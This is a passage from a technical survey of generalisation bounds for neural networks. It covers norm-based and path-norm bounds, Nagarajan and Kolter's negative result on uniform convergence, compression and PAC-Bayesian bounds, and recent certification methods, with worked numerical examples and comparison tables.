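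Golowich and colleagues keep the product of Frobenius norms and attack the factor of 2 for each layer. They peel the exponential of λ times the sum of signed outputs, and take the logarithm at the end. Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but inside the logarithm these factors add up to L ln 2 instead of multiplying. Write P for the product of the Frobenius norms and Q for √(Σ‖x_i‖²). Then

m · Rad(H) ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + λP²Q²/2 + PQ.

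The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2L ln 2)/(PQ), where it equals PQ(√(2L ln 2) + 1). Ignoring constants, the complexity term is now

√L · R · F_1 F_2 … F_L / (γ√m).

Another theorem by Golowich and colleagues removes the explicit dependence on depth, but introduces a term that shrinks as m^(-1/4) instead of m^(-1/2). It requires the product of the norms to stay below a constant. They call this condition quite restrictive in practice, since the product is 2^L if each layer's weight matrix has Frobenius norm 2.

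The product of norms is much harder to remove. Golowich and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of these classes grows with such a product. A bound for ReLU networks also cannot rely on spectral norms alone. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, show that when only the spectral norms are limited, the number of examples needed grows with the width, even with one hidden layer. They illustrate the cause with an n-by-n matrix whose entries are 1/√n with random signs. Its expected spectral norm stays below a constant for every n. Taking the absolute value of every entry raises the norm to √n, because the signs no longer cancel. A ReLU similarly removes negative values that would otherwise cancel positive ones. Vardi and colleagues prove that limiting the spectral norms is enough when the activation function is sufficiently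 smooth.

### Five layers and 50,000 examples

For a network with five layers, inputs of length 1 and a margin of at least 10 on each of 50,000 training examples, the factor √(L/m) is √(5/50,000) = 0.01. The table gives the complexity terms of the two Frobenius bounds, without the constants in the second.

| Frobenius norm of each layer | Product of the five norms | Term with 2^(L−1) | Term with √L |
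|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 716 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 7.3 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 243 | 1.7 | 0.24 |

A Frobenius norm of 10 is not unusually large, since a 100-by-100 matrix that preserves the length of every vector has exactly that norm. Reducing the norm's term in the bound from 100 to 1 by adding data would take 10,000 times as many examples, or 500 million. Reducing the norm of each layer from 10 to 4 has the same effect. The bound is thus much more sensitive to the norms than to the amount of data.

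The constants matter near the threshold. With the exact factor √(2L ln 2) + 1 and the factor of 2 from the margin bound, the entry of 0.24 becomes 0.79. For two classes, the bound is still non-vacuous, but it only guarantees an error rate of at most 79%, whereas a coin flip has an expected error rate of 50%.

In the same example, with inputs of length 1, the score cannot exceed the product of the five norms, so the margin cannot either. The margin of 10 is about 4% of this maximum when each norm is 3, and 0.01% when each norm is 10. If the margin reached the maximum, the term would be 0.01. The bound is large when the layers could in principle amplify some input far more than they amplify the training inputs.

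### One function, many sets of weights

A further defect of the layer norms comes from a symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged but can change the norms.

If all four weights are 1 in a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, each layer has norm √2 and the product of the norms is 2. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 changes the layers to (100, 1) and (0.01, 1), which raises the product to about 100. The network makes the same predictions with the same margins, but the bound is about 50 times larger. The spectral norms change in the same way, so Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound also gets worse.

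Neyshabur and colleagues address this with the path norm, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input coordinate to the output and sums these products over all paths. In the example, the two paths contribute 1 + 1 before the rescaling and 100 × 0.01 + 1 × 1 afterwards, so the path norm is 2 both times. A large network has too many paths to list, but its path norm is the output of a single forward pass with every weight replaced by its absolute value, no biases and an input whose coordinates are all 1.

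If φ is the path norm and R_max is the largest absolute value of any coordinate of a training input, Neyshabur and colleagues' complexity term, after division by the margin, is

2^L · φ · R_max · √(ln 2k) / (γ√m).

The exponential factor appears again here, but the method of Golowich and colleagues reduces it to √(L + ln k) for a closely related norm, the largest sum of absolute incoming weights of any unit in each layer.

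The path norm is invariant to rescaling, but networks that compute the same function can have different path norms. For example, two hidden units with identical incoming weights, and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, cancel in the output but increase the path norm, because it depends only on the magnitudes of the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues also object that penalising the path norm does not encourage feature reuse, which is a common explanation of why deep networks work well. This is because any function that a layered network can compute has a representation with the smallest possible path norm in which no hidden unit feeds more than one other unit.

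### Measuring the network on its training inputs

Using a product of norms means assuming that each layer stretches its input as much as it can. This happens only if the output of every layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For a trained network, one can measure how large the hidden outputs actually are.

Suppose a network has five layers, each with spectral norm 2, and inputs of length 1. The spectral norms then limit the vector entering the fifth layer to length 2⁴ = 16. If the longest such vector on any training input has length 1.5, a bound that could use this measured length would improve by a factor of more than 10 at this layer. The product of the later layers' spectral norms also limits how much a small change at one layer can alter the final score, but the derivatives of the trained network at the training inputs may be much smaller than this product.

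Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang (2018) used measurements of this kind to compress networks. They added noise to hidden layers of trained networks and found that later layers damped it. A network that damps noise also tolerates small errors in its weights, so they could replace its weight matrices with ones described by fewer numbers, and bound the error by counting those numbers. The resulting guarantee covers only the compressed network. Wei and Ma (2019) bounded the error of the original network. Their complexity term replaces the product of norms with the lengths of the hidden outputs and the derivatives between layers, both measured on the training sample.

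Such bounds rely on measurements that apply only to the training inputs, whereas the matrix norms in a norm product limit each matrix's effect on every input. A network could have short hidden outputs on the training sample and long ones everywhere else. The true error is an average over all inputs that D might produce, so a complexity term based on measurements on fresh inputs would depend on the unknown D, and nobody could compute it from the training sample. Chapter 6 of Nagarajan's thesis addresses this problem by proving that the measured properties carry over from the training data to fresh data.

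The proof treats each property as an additional loss. For the first layer, this is a second ramp loss that is 0 if the layer's hidden output is shorter than some limit b, and 1 if it is longer than 2b. If this loss is 0 on the whole training sample, uniform convergence implies that the hidden output is longer than 2b on only a small share of fresh inputs. For the remaining inputs, the proof can use 2b instead of the worst case allowed by the norms, which makes the corresponding statement about the second layer easier to prove. The proof repeats this argument for each layer up to the output and adds up the shares of exceptional inputs.

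In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) call this technique loss function augmentation and credit it with greatly weakening the exponential dependence on depth. Their version for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to many small patches of an image, replaces the product of the norms of all the layers below a given layer with the largest patch norm measured at that layer. Such a bound is training-sample-dependent, but its value is the same for a new input on which the hidden outputs are short as for one of the exceptions.

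### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept the form of these bounds but replaced the quantities in them with smaller ones, such as the distance of the trained weights from the initialisation, the random weights from which training starts. Training often changes the weights only slightly, so this distance can be much smaller than the size of the weights themselves. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound can use this distance if the initial weights serve as the reference matrices, but the bound grows with the width because it includes a sum over units.

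Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the distance from initialisation with the path norm for networks with one hidden layer. For each hidden unit, they multiply the distance its incoming weights have moved by the absolute value of its outgoing weight, then add up the products. If there are 10,000 hidden units with outgoing weights of 0.01, and each unit's incoming weight vector starts with length 1 and moves by 0.01, the path norm is about 100 when measured from zero and 1 when measured from the initialisation.

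A second term in Lei and Xie's bound accounts for the hidden outputs that the initial weights produce on the training inputs. The part that contains the new path norm grows only logarithmically with the width. The proof covers any activation function with a limited slope, whereas the classical peeling argument requires the scaling property of the ReLU. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity that matches the upper bound up to a constant factor, and they report values of their generalisation bound below 1 for networks with many more weights than training examples. The restriction to one hidden layer is substantial, because much of the difficulty in the older bounds comes from multiplying norms across layers.

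Ledent and colleagues instead use the fact that the weight matrices of trained networks tend to have approximately low rank. A matrix stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values, and its rank is the number of these that are non-zero. The sum of the p-th powers of the singular values interpolates between two measures of complexity. It equals the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2 and approaches the rank as p approaches 0, because the contribution of each non-zero singular value approaches 1.

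Weight decay gives a theoretical reason to expect small values of p. In a network without activation functions, the L weight matrices multiply to a single matrix. Weight decay penalises the squared weights of all the layers, which here has the same effect as penalising the sum of the product matrix's singular values, each raised to the power p = 2/L. With ten layers, p is 0.2, and the penalty is close to a penalty on the rank.

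The bound by Ledent and colleagues holds for all values of p at once, and p can be chosen separately for each layer. The exponent on the product of spectral norms falls to 0 as p does, so the product nearly disappears for matrices of low rank. The bound then requires about nrL² training examples for width n, rank r and L layers, up to constants and logarithms. With n = 1,000, r = 20 and L = 5, this is 500,000 examples. Matrices of full rank would need 25 million, 50 times as many. With only 50,000 examples, the complexity term would be about 3 even at rank 20, which makes the bound vacuous.

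Two further refinements use the PAC-Bayesian approach, which bounds the average error of a random network. The user chooses a distribution P over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data, and a second distribution Q, called the posterior, afterwards. The average true error under Q exceeds the average training error by at most an amount that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which measures how much Q differs from P.

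Norms appear in the bound when Q is the trained weights plus random noise. If P is Gaussian noise of the same variance σ² around zero, the divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so more noise gives a better bound. But for the guarantee to hold for the network without noise, the noise must, with probability at least one half, change every output by less than a quarter of the margin. The product of spectral norms limits how far the noise can move the outputs, and therefore how large σ can be. Neyshabur and others used this argument in 2017 to derive a bound that contains both spectral and Frobenius norms. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky showed that it never improves on their own bound.

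Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, attribute part of the looseness to using the same noise level for every weight. The output may be much more sensitive to some weights than to others, and a single level has to be low enough for the most sensitive ones. They record these sensitivities in a matrix and choose the noise that minimises the divergence, with more noise on weights that affect the output less. Different assumptions about the matrix, such as the repeated pattern of weights in a convolutional layer, yield different bounds. Several earlier results follow as special cases, and Yi and colleagues describe the new bounds as comparable to or tighter than existing ones.

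The KL divergence also has the rescaling problem. In a network with a single hidden unit, multiplying the incoming weight by λ and dividing the outgoing weight by λ makes the divergence grow like λ², while the function stays the same. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, prove that the bound remains valid if the divergence compares only features of the weights that no rescaling changes, such as the products along paths together with the signs of the weights. This divergence is never larger than the original, but it is hard to compute. In practice, they instead search all fixed rescalings of the prior and the posterior for the smallest divergence, using an algorithm that provably finds it. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the divergence typically fell by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, which made some vacuous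 bounds non-vacuous.

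## Whether the bounds follow the measured error of trained networks

A correct bound can still be of little use for understanding a trained network. It is more useful if it is below 1, and preferably below the error rate of guessing. It should also be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap, and it should shrink about as fast as the error does when the training sample grows.

A bound can have one of these properties without the others. A bound equal to 1,000 times the gap would rank networks perfectly and shrink at the right rate, but it would be vacuous for any gap above 0.1%. The VC bound shrinks at roughly the rate 1/√m, but it has the same value whether the network is trained on true or random labels. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) add that a bound should change with width and depth as the error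 does, grow with the share of corrupted labels, and apply to the unmodified network that training produced. They knew of no bound that did all of this.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues tested how well about 40 complexity measures rank networks by their generalisation gap. They varied seven training choices: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimisation algorithm, and dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Three settings of each choice gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because if the final losses had differed, the training loss alone could have predicted the gap.

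Jiang and colleagues scored each measure with Kendall's rank coefficient τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap and as −1 if it has the smaller gap, and τ is the average over all pairs. A perfect measure scores 1 and a random one about 0. A high τ can be misleading, because a measure based only on network depth, and otherwise random, would score 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differ in a single training choice, and averaged the results over the seven choices. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this controlled version.

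The table gives both scores for some of the measures, and τ within groups of networks that differ only in depth or only in dropout. The last row is a benchmark that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the true gap.

| Measure | τ, all pairs | Controlled score | Depth only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0.000 |
| Bound with product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
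| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| PAC-Bayesian bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | −0.076 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

A τ of −0.537 means that the spectral bound orders about 77% of the pairs wrongly. The bound's score is also negative for each of the seven training choices. Deeper networks in this collection tended to have smaller gaps, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product of norms. Dropout usually reduces the gap too, but the norms rose when Jiang and colleagues increased dropout. Reversing the spectral measure would give a fair predictor of the gap, but no theorem supports the reversed version.

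The path norm does much better. Its τ over all pairs is barely above the depth-only measure's, but its controlled score is nearly three times as high, so it captures more than depth. Sharpness, which measures how little the weights can move before the training error exceeds 10%, does best of the measures in the table.

A looser bound can also rank networks more accurately than a tighter one. A PAC-Bayesian bound uses random changes to the weights, while a related sharpness bound uses the worst change of a given size. The sharpness bound is always larger, so its guarantee is weaker, but it ranked the networks better, with a τ of 0.400 against 0.293.

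Correlations of this kind can still mislead. In 2020 Dziugaite and others re-examined the method in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* and objected that averages can hide a measure's failures. They proposed judging each measure by its performance under the least favourable conditions. In the table, for example, the PAC-Bayesian bound has the second-best controlled score, but its ranking is slightly worse than chance when only dropout changes. A theory that explained the gap would have to work in that case too.

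### Bounds that grow with the training sample

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the bounds shrink with more data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on between 128 and 32,768 handwritten digits from MNIST. They updated the weights after each example and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which makes the networks comparable across sample sizes.

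As the number of training examples m increased, the test error fell as m^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their initialisation grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m. The bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and the PAC-Bayesian bound by Neyshabur and others both have this distance and this product in the numerator and √m in the denominator. The numerators outgrew √m, and the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, going from 128 to 32,768 examples divides the error by about 11 and multiplies the bounds by about 43.

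A bound based on the number of weights would have shrunk as the number of training examples, m, grew, because the number of weights does not depend on m. Replacing the weight count with norms introduced a further dependence on m that the older bounds lack.

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether several changes would remove the bounds' growth with m. A larger margin threshold did not. Measuring distance from a better reference point than the initialisation would not have helped either, because the weights learned from two independent training samples also moved further apart as m grew. The distance still increased with m under a squared loss, for which the weights do not diverge. The bounds' dependence on m improved with larger batches, so the exponent of 0.68 is specific to this training setup. But the error fell in this setup too, so a satisfactory explanation of the error should cover this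 setup.

### Flipping the noise

These measurements do not settle whether a better norm would give bounds that follow the measured error. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore constructed an example in which uniform convergence fails even with the best choice of function class.

Each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first part encodes the label as x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second part is noise, with D independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 32/D each, so its squared length is close to 32. The classifier is linear, with output w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and training takes one gradient step from zero. This gives w₁ = 2mu, which points in the right direction, and w₂ = Σ y_i x₂,i, the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

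On a new example, the first part contributes 4y to the output. The second part contributes the inner product of two unrelated noise vectors, which has a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D). If D is 1,024 times m, this standard deviation is 1. The classifier is then wrong only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its true error is about 0.003%.

The i-th training example's own noise is one of the terms in w₂, so the noise part contributes about 32y_i and the output is about 36y_i. If we flip the sign of the noise x₂,i and keep x₁,i and the label fixed, the output becomes about 4y_i − 32y_i = −28y_i, which has the wrong sign. The classifier therefore misclassifies every example in the flipped version of its training sample, although it correctly classifies nearly all fresh examples.

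The flipped sample S′ is as likely as the original S because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound need not hold on a set of samples with total probability δ, but this set must be the same for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, then S and S′ each lie outside the set with probability at least 3/4, so both lie outside it with probability at least 1/2. For some such pair, the function learned from S has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on S′. The bound on the difference between true error and sample error must hold for this function on S′, so it must be close to 1.

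The theorem makes this precise for what Nagarajan and Kolter call the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound. They discard any samples of total probability at most δ and keep only the functions that training outputs on the remaining samples. They then take the largest absolute difference between true error and sample error over all pairs of a kept function and a kept sample. If D is large enough relative to m, the generalisation gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but this largest difference is at least 1 − ε. The class cannot be restricted further without dropping functions that training produces.

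The example also reproduces the behaviour of the norms on MNIST. The length of the weight vector is about 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36. The complexity term in the margin bound for linear functions stays at about 1.9 however large m is, because the weight norm grows in proportion to √m.

### Two concentric spheres

A linear classifier with thousands of noise coordinates per training example is an unusual model, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a network trained in the ordinary way. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each input is labelled by its sphere. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on m examples, with m ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly as 1/√m.

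They then moved every training input straight onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, since the inputs are uniform on both spheres. The network misclassified all of it, even with 60,000 points. Plots show the decision boundary bending around each training input, so that the nearest point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side. Around random inputs, the boundary usually runs between the spheres.

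The argument from the linear example then applies, except that the misclassification is observed in an experiment rather than proved. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple at a large scale but has many small fluctuations near the training data. These fluctuations would occupy too little of the input space to affect the true error, but would still make uniform convergence fail.

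### How far the negative result reaches

The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference in both directions. On the flipped sample, the learned function looks much worse than it is. A user only needs protection from functions that look better than they are, so a one-sided bound might still work. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques bound both sides and are not straightforward to make one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are usually presented as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

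A two-sided bound that varies from function to function is also nearly vacuous for most training samples, because the learned function has its own bad sample among those the bound must cover. The result does not rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It also does not apply to bounds from held-out data, and 10,000 fresh examples would easily certify the linear classifier.

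Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in 2020 with *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They accepted that the learned classifier in such examples does not belong to any fixed class with a tight two-sided bound. They proposed comparing it with a surrogate, a second predictor that depends on the first and does belong to such a class. The true error of the learned classifier is then at most the surrogate's true error plus the difference between the two.

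Setting w₂ to zero in the linear example gives a surrogate with few weights, so uniform convergence works for it. The Gaussian calculation above shows that restoring w₂ adds only about 0.003% to the error. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this simplified classifier, and objected that a bound on it does not fully explain why the original generalises. The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ on whether an argument still counts as uniform convergence if it needs a separate step for the difference between the two predictors. That step used exact knowledge of the distribution, which is not available for photographs.

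### Why no formula is tight everywhere

The failures described so far are failures of particular techniques. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether any formula could do better. They consider every way of estimating the true error from the learned function and the training sample, and call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for all training methods and all distributions.

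For a class of VC dimension d and a training sample of at most d/2 examples, no such formula exists. The proof reuses the setting that limits VC bounds, in which the class shatters d equally likely inputs, coin flips determine their labels, and the training sample omits at least half of the inputs. It compares two training methods. One always outputs the same function, which happens to match every label and so has a true error of 0. The other outputs a random function that fits the training sample and has a true error of at least about 1/4.

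In both cases, the formula receives a function that fits the training sample perfectly, and its two inputs give no way to tell which method produced that function. An estimate of 1/8 would be off by at least 1/8 in one of the cases, and any other estimate would do worse in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that every formula fails in this way with probability close to 1/2, either for methods of the first kind or for roughly half of all combinations of a labelling and a method that fits the sample. With n training examples and a VC dimension of d, the unavoidable inaccuracy is about (d − n)/(4d), which is 0.24 for 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of 1.65 million.

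The lower limits on VC bounds given earlier apply to bounds that use only the class. This theorem extends to bounds that also use the weights, the margins or the hidden outputs on the training sample. It does not apply to bounds that use a held-out set, because that set provides evidence beyond the training sample.

Letting the formula depend on the training method sometimes helps. For example, if a method always outputs the same function, its training error is a good estimate of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off: if a method learns some part of a rich class well, no formula can estimate its error accurately for every distribution. One of their examples uses linear functions modulo 11, which give each input one of 11 labels. Any two of these functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the true error is either 0 or about 0.91. A method that favours some of these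 functions does well when the labels come from one of them. But when the labels come from another function, a favoured function may still fit the training sample equally well, and the method then outputs it. Any estimate of the method's error is off by at least 0.45 in more than 40% of cases.

How much this matters for real networks depends on the labels. The theorem allows any labelling, including arbitrary labels on photographs, whereas the labels of real photographs follow patterns. Gastpar and colleagues do not claim that a particular bound must be loose for a particular network. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for networks with more weights than examples state the distributions on which it is meant to be tight, or the properties of the training method on which it relies. They also acknowledge that some researchers may not consider uniform tightness important, since anyone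 can check whether a bound is tight for a given network.

### Short descriptions and random networks

Despite these limits, several methods produce bounds below 1 for realistic networks. Most of the early methods changed the network before bounding its error. In the PAC-Bayesian approach, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) searched for the distribution over weights that gave the best bound, so their bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from that distribution. In 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and others lowered the MNIST bound to about 2.3%, for a network with random weights and a test error of about 1.4%.

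Compression bounds use the length of a network's description. Suppose that a code chosen before training describes the function h in ℓ(h) bits, and that no description is the beginning of another. Give each function a failure probability of δ · 2^(−ℓ(h)). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give, for all functions at once,

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

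With 50,000 examples, the slack is below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The small Inception network from the random-label experiments has 1.65 million weights, or 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits each. Compression bounds therefore require training that produces a compressible network. One way is to restrict the weights to a low-dimensional subspace and round the coordinates, in which case the guarantee covers the rounded network.

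Lotfi and others (2024) extended this to language models. Their method, SubLoRA, confines training to a small subspace of low-rank changes to the weights. Their bound on the resulting models' loss is lower than the loss from random guessing. Finzi and others (2025) studied models whose size and amount of training text grow together. Their bound depends on the number of parameters per token (a word or part of a word), the variance of the loss, and the error from rounding the weights. As the models grow, the number of parameters per token stays constant and the other two quantities fall, so the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks. In this respect it follows the measured trend, unlike the norm-based bounds on MNIST.

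### Certifying the original network

Two works from 2026 give bounds for the trained network itself. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a surrogate, as Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy did, but they measure the difference instead of deriving it from a known distribution. Let f be the network of interest and h a surrogate with a good bound of its own. The network f can err only on inputs where h errs or where the two disagree, so

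L_D(f) ≤ L_D(h) + (probability that f and h give different labels).

An unlabelled set that played no part in training is enough to measure how often two networks disagree, and Langford's exact binomial bound turns the observed rate into a guarantee on the true rate.

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound a network's error using its own last hidden layer. They split the training sample into five parts and train five additional networks, each on four of the parts. For each additional network, they classify the inputs in the remaining part by a vote among the nearest training examples, measuring distance between the outputs of the last hidden layer. The bound on the original network's error is the sum of three rates plus confidence margins. The rates are the error of this nearest-neighbour vote, its disagreement with the additional network, and the disagreement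 between the additional and the original network. For a 50-layer network (ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10, the three rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the margins raise the total to 12.4%, compared with a measured error of 4.3%.

The next table compares results for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first three rows come from a comparison by Göring and colleagues. The figures for the norm-based bound come from Bazinet and colleagues, who computed a recent version of that bound. The confidence levels differ slightly.

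| Bound | Network covered | MNIST: test error, bound | CIFAR-10: test error, bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, Dziugaite and Roy | random | 2.5%, 17% | – |
| PAC-Bayes, Pérez-Ortiz and others | random | 1.4%, 2.3% | – |
| Compression, Lotfi and others (2022) | compressed | 1%, 11.6% | bound 58.2% |
| Norm-based | original | 0.5%, 3 × 10⁸ % | 5.8%, 4 × 10²¹ % |
| Surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues | original | 0.5%, 1.8% | 5.8%, 17.4% |
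| Nearest neighbours, Göring and colleagues (ResNet-18) | original | 0.6%, 2.6% | 4.7%, 13.0% |

On CIFAR-100, Göring and colleagues obtain a bound of 44.6% for a ResNet-50 with a test error of 19.4%. They call their CIFAR-100 bounds the first non-vacuous ones they know of for unmodified networks. The restriction to unmodified networks is necessary because their comparison lists an earlier compression bound of 94.6%, slightly below the 99% error rate of guessing among 100 classes.

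These are large improvements on the norm-based bounds, but much of the tightness comes from held-out data. The best surrogate in Bazinet and colleagues' experiments was a network trained on a random subset of the training sample and tested on the rest, so its bound is an ordinary held-out bound. Their compressed surrogates were first trained without compression on 20% of the MNIST data or 50% of the CIFAR-10 data. The part that the compression bound then had to account for took only 30 to 40 bytes, and on CIFAR-10 it hardly improved the network, if at all.

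The surrogate method also raises the bound for some inputs that the original network classifies correctly. If the original network f is right and the surrogate h is wrong, the input adds to both the surrogate's error and the disagreement between the two. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a test error of about 15% and a bound of 20%. The original network had a test error under 6%, but its bound was 35%.

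Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. If those images had been labelled and the error on them had equalled the test error, Hoeffding's inequality alone would have given a bound of about 7.4% at the same 99% confidence, compared with 17.4% for the best surrogate. Their method is useful when new inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. It can also guarantee that a replacement model rarely disagrees with the original, without bounding the error of either. For 4-bit versions of two language models, the guaranteed disagreement was at most about 2% on product reviews.

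In Göring and colleagues' method, the labels of the held-out data could bound the additional network's error directly. This bound would be tighter than the one that uses the nearest-neighbour vote, because the vote's error plus its disagreement with the network is never smaller than the network's own error. The method includes the vote for diagnosis. When Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 trained on partly corrupted labels, its test error rose and then fell. The vote's error decreased throughout, and only its disagreement with the network peaked. The hidden layer therefore already separated the classes well at widths where the final layer used that separation poorly.

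They also trained networks with a penalty that pushes apart the hidden outputs of examples from the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards chance and the nearest-neighbour vote also got worse. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the penalty does not constrain the network's predictions on the training sample. However, a penalty on every hidden layer may change more than the arrangement of the classes.

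### Counting the directions that the features use

Li and Xu take the opposite course and try to bound the gap without held-out data. The complexity d(f) in their bound, the pointwise Riemannian dimension, depends on how many directions the hidden outputs of each layer occupy. For layer widths d_0 to d_L, and with r_l as the effective number of directions among the outputs of layer l, the bound on the gap has roughly the form

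√( Σ_l (d_l + d_(l−1)) · r_(l−1) / n ).

Directions in which the hidden outputs barely vary add little to the dimension r. If a layer has 1,000 units but its outputs lie close to a plane, r is about 2. In this simplified form, the bound contains no product of norms. In Li and Xu's experiments, r decreased as networks became larger, as did the measured error.

The values can still be large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expression for five layers of width 1,000 and 50,000 examples is √(r/5), which is below 1 only if r, the average number of directions the hidden outputs use, is less than five. Li and Xu report that most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective rank near zero, so small values of r are plausible.

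A more basic difficulty is that nobody can compute the version of Li and Xu's bound that needs no further conditions, because it uses the hidden outputs on the whole distribution D as well as on the training sample. A second theorem uses only the outputs on the training sample, but it requires a condition that must hold for all weights in the class at the same time. In the directions that the training outputs occupy, the outputs on fresh inputs may be larger on average by at most a constant factor, and in all other directions they must be negligible.

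A network could violate this condition by compressing the training inputs into a few directions and spreading fresh inputs over many. Li and Xu say that proving the condition from simpler properties of the features is a substantive open problem. Nagarajan's thesis solved a similar problem for the lengths of hidden outputs. If someone proved the condition for a realistic class of distributions, the theorem would have the kind of explicit assumption that Gastpar and colleagues recommend.

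### How much of the puzzle remains

Researchers disagree on what these results leave unexplained. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argued that PAC-Bayesian and compression bounds already account for much of what others call mysterious. In his view, a network can have a very flexible function class and still generalise if training prefers simple solutions among those that fit. The description-length bound is consistent with this view because it allows every function in the class but increases with the length of a function's description. It would therefore be large for a network that memorised random labels and small for a compressible network.

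The argument is convincing for a network that training has already found, but it does not explain why training finds a compressible one. Göring and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own bound, which measures how well the hidden layer separates the classes but does not explain how gradient descent produces that separation. Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments also complicate the argument, because a network with low error can have a decision boundary full of small irregularities that a short description would lose.

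Every bound in this section, tight or loose, gives one number per network. In the two-spheres experiment, a held-out bound would correctly certify a small error, yet for each training input the network would still misclassify a point only 0.1 away.

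## The objection that one number per model ignores the input

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Unreliable Predictions by Shattering a Neural Network*, object to generalisation bounds on this ground: "by providing one scalar per model, they are input-agnostic". (The same work also appeared under the title *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*.)

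Ji and colleagues distinguish model selection from sample selection. Choosing between models requires a bound on each model's average error. Sample selection means deciding which of a model's predictions to use, and it requires a number that changes with the input. Ji and colleagues consider sample selection critical for safe deployment, because even the best model makes mistakes and its users need a way to discard them. They illustrate the difference with a small network trained on two crescents of points in the plane. A standard bound has the same value everywhere in the plane, whereas a map of unreliability can mark where the network is more likely to be wrong.

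The objection is that a generalisation bound limits a model's average error over inputs, but the model errs more on some inputs than on others, and people act on single predictions. They therefore cannot use the bound, however tight, to decide which predictions to trust. How much this matters depends on how far each of these premises holds.

### What an average implies for a group

The true error is an average, but an average still limits the error on any large group of inputs. Suppose a group holds a share g of all inputs. Errors inside the group contribute g times the group's error rate to the true error, and errors elsewhere cannot make a negative contribution. Therefore

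error rate in the group ≤ L_D(h) / g.

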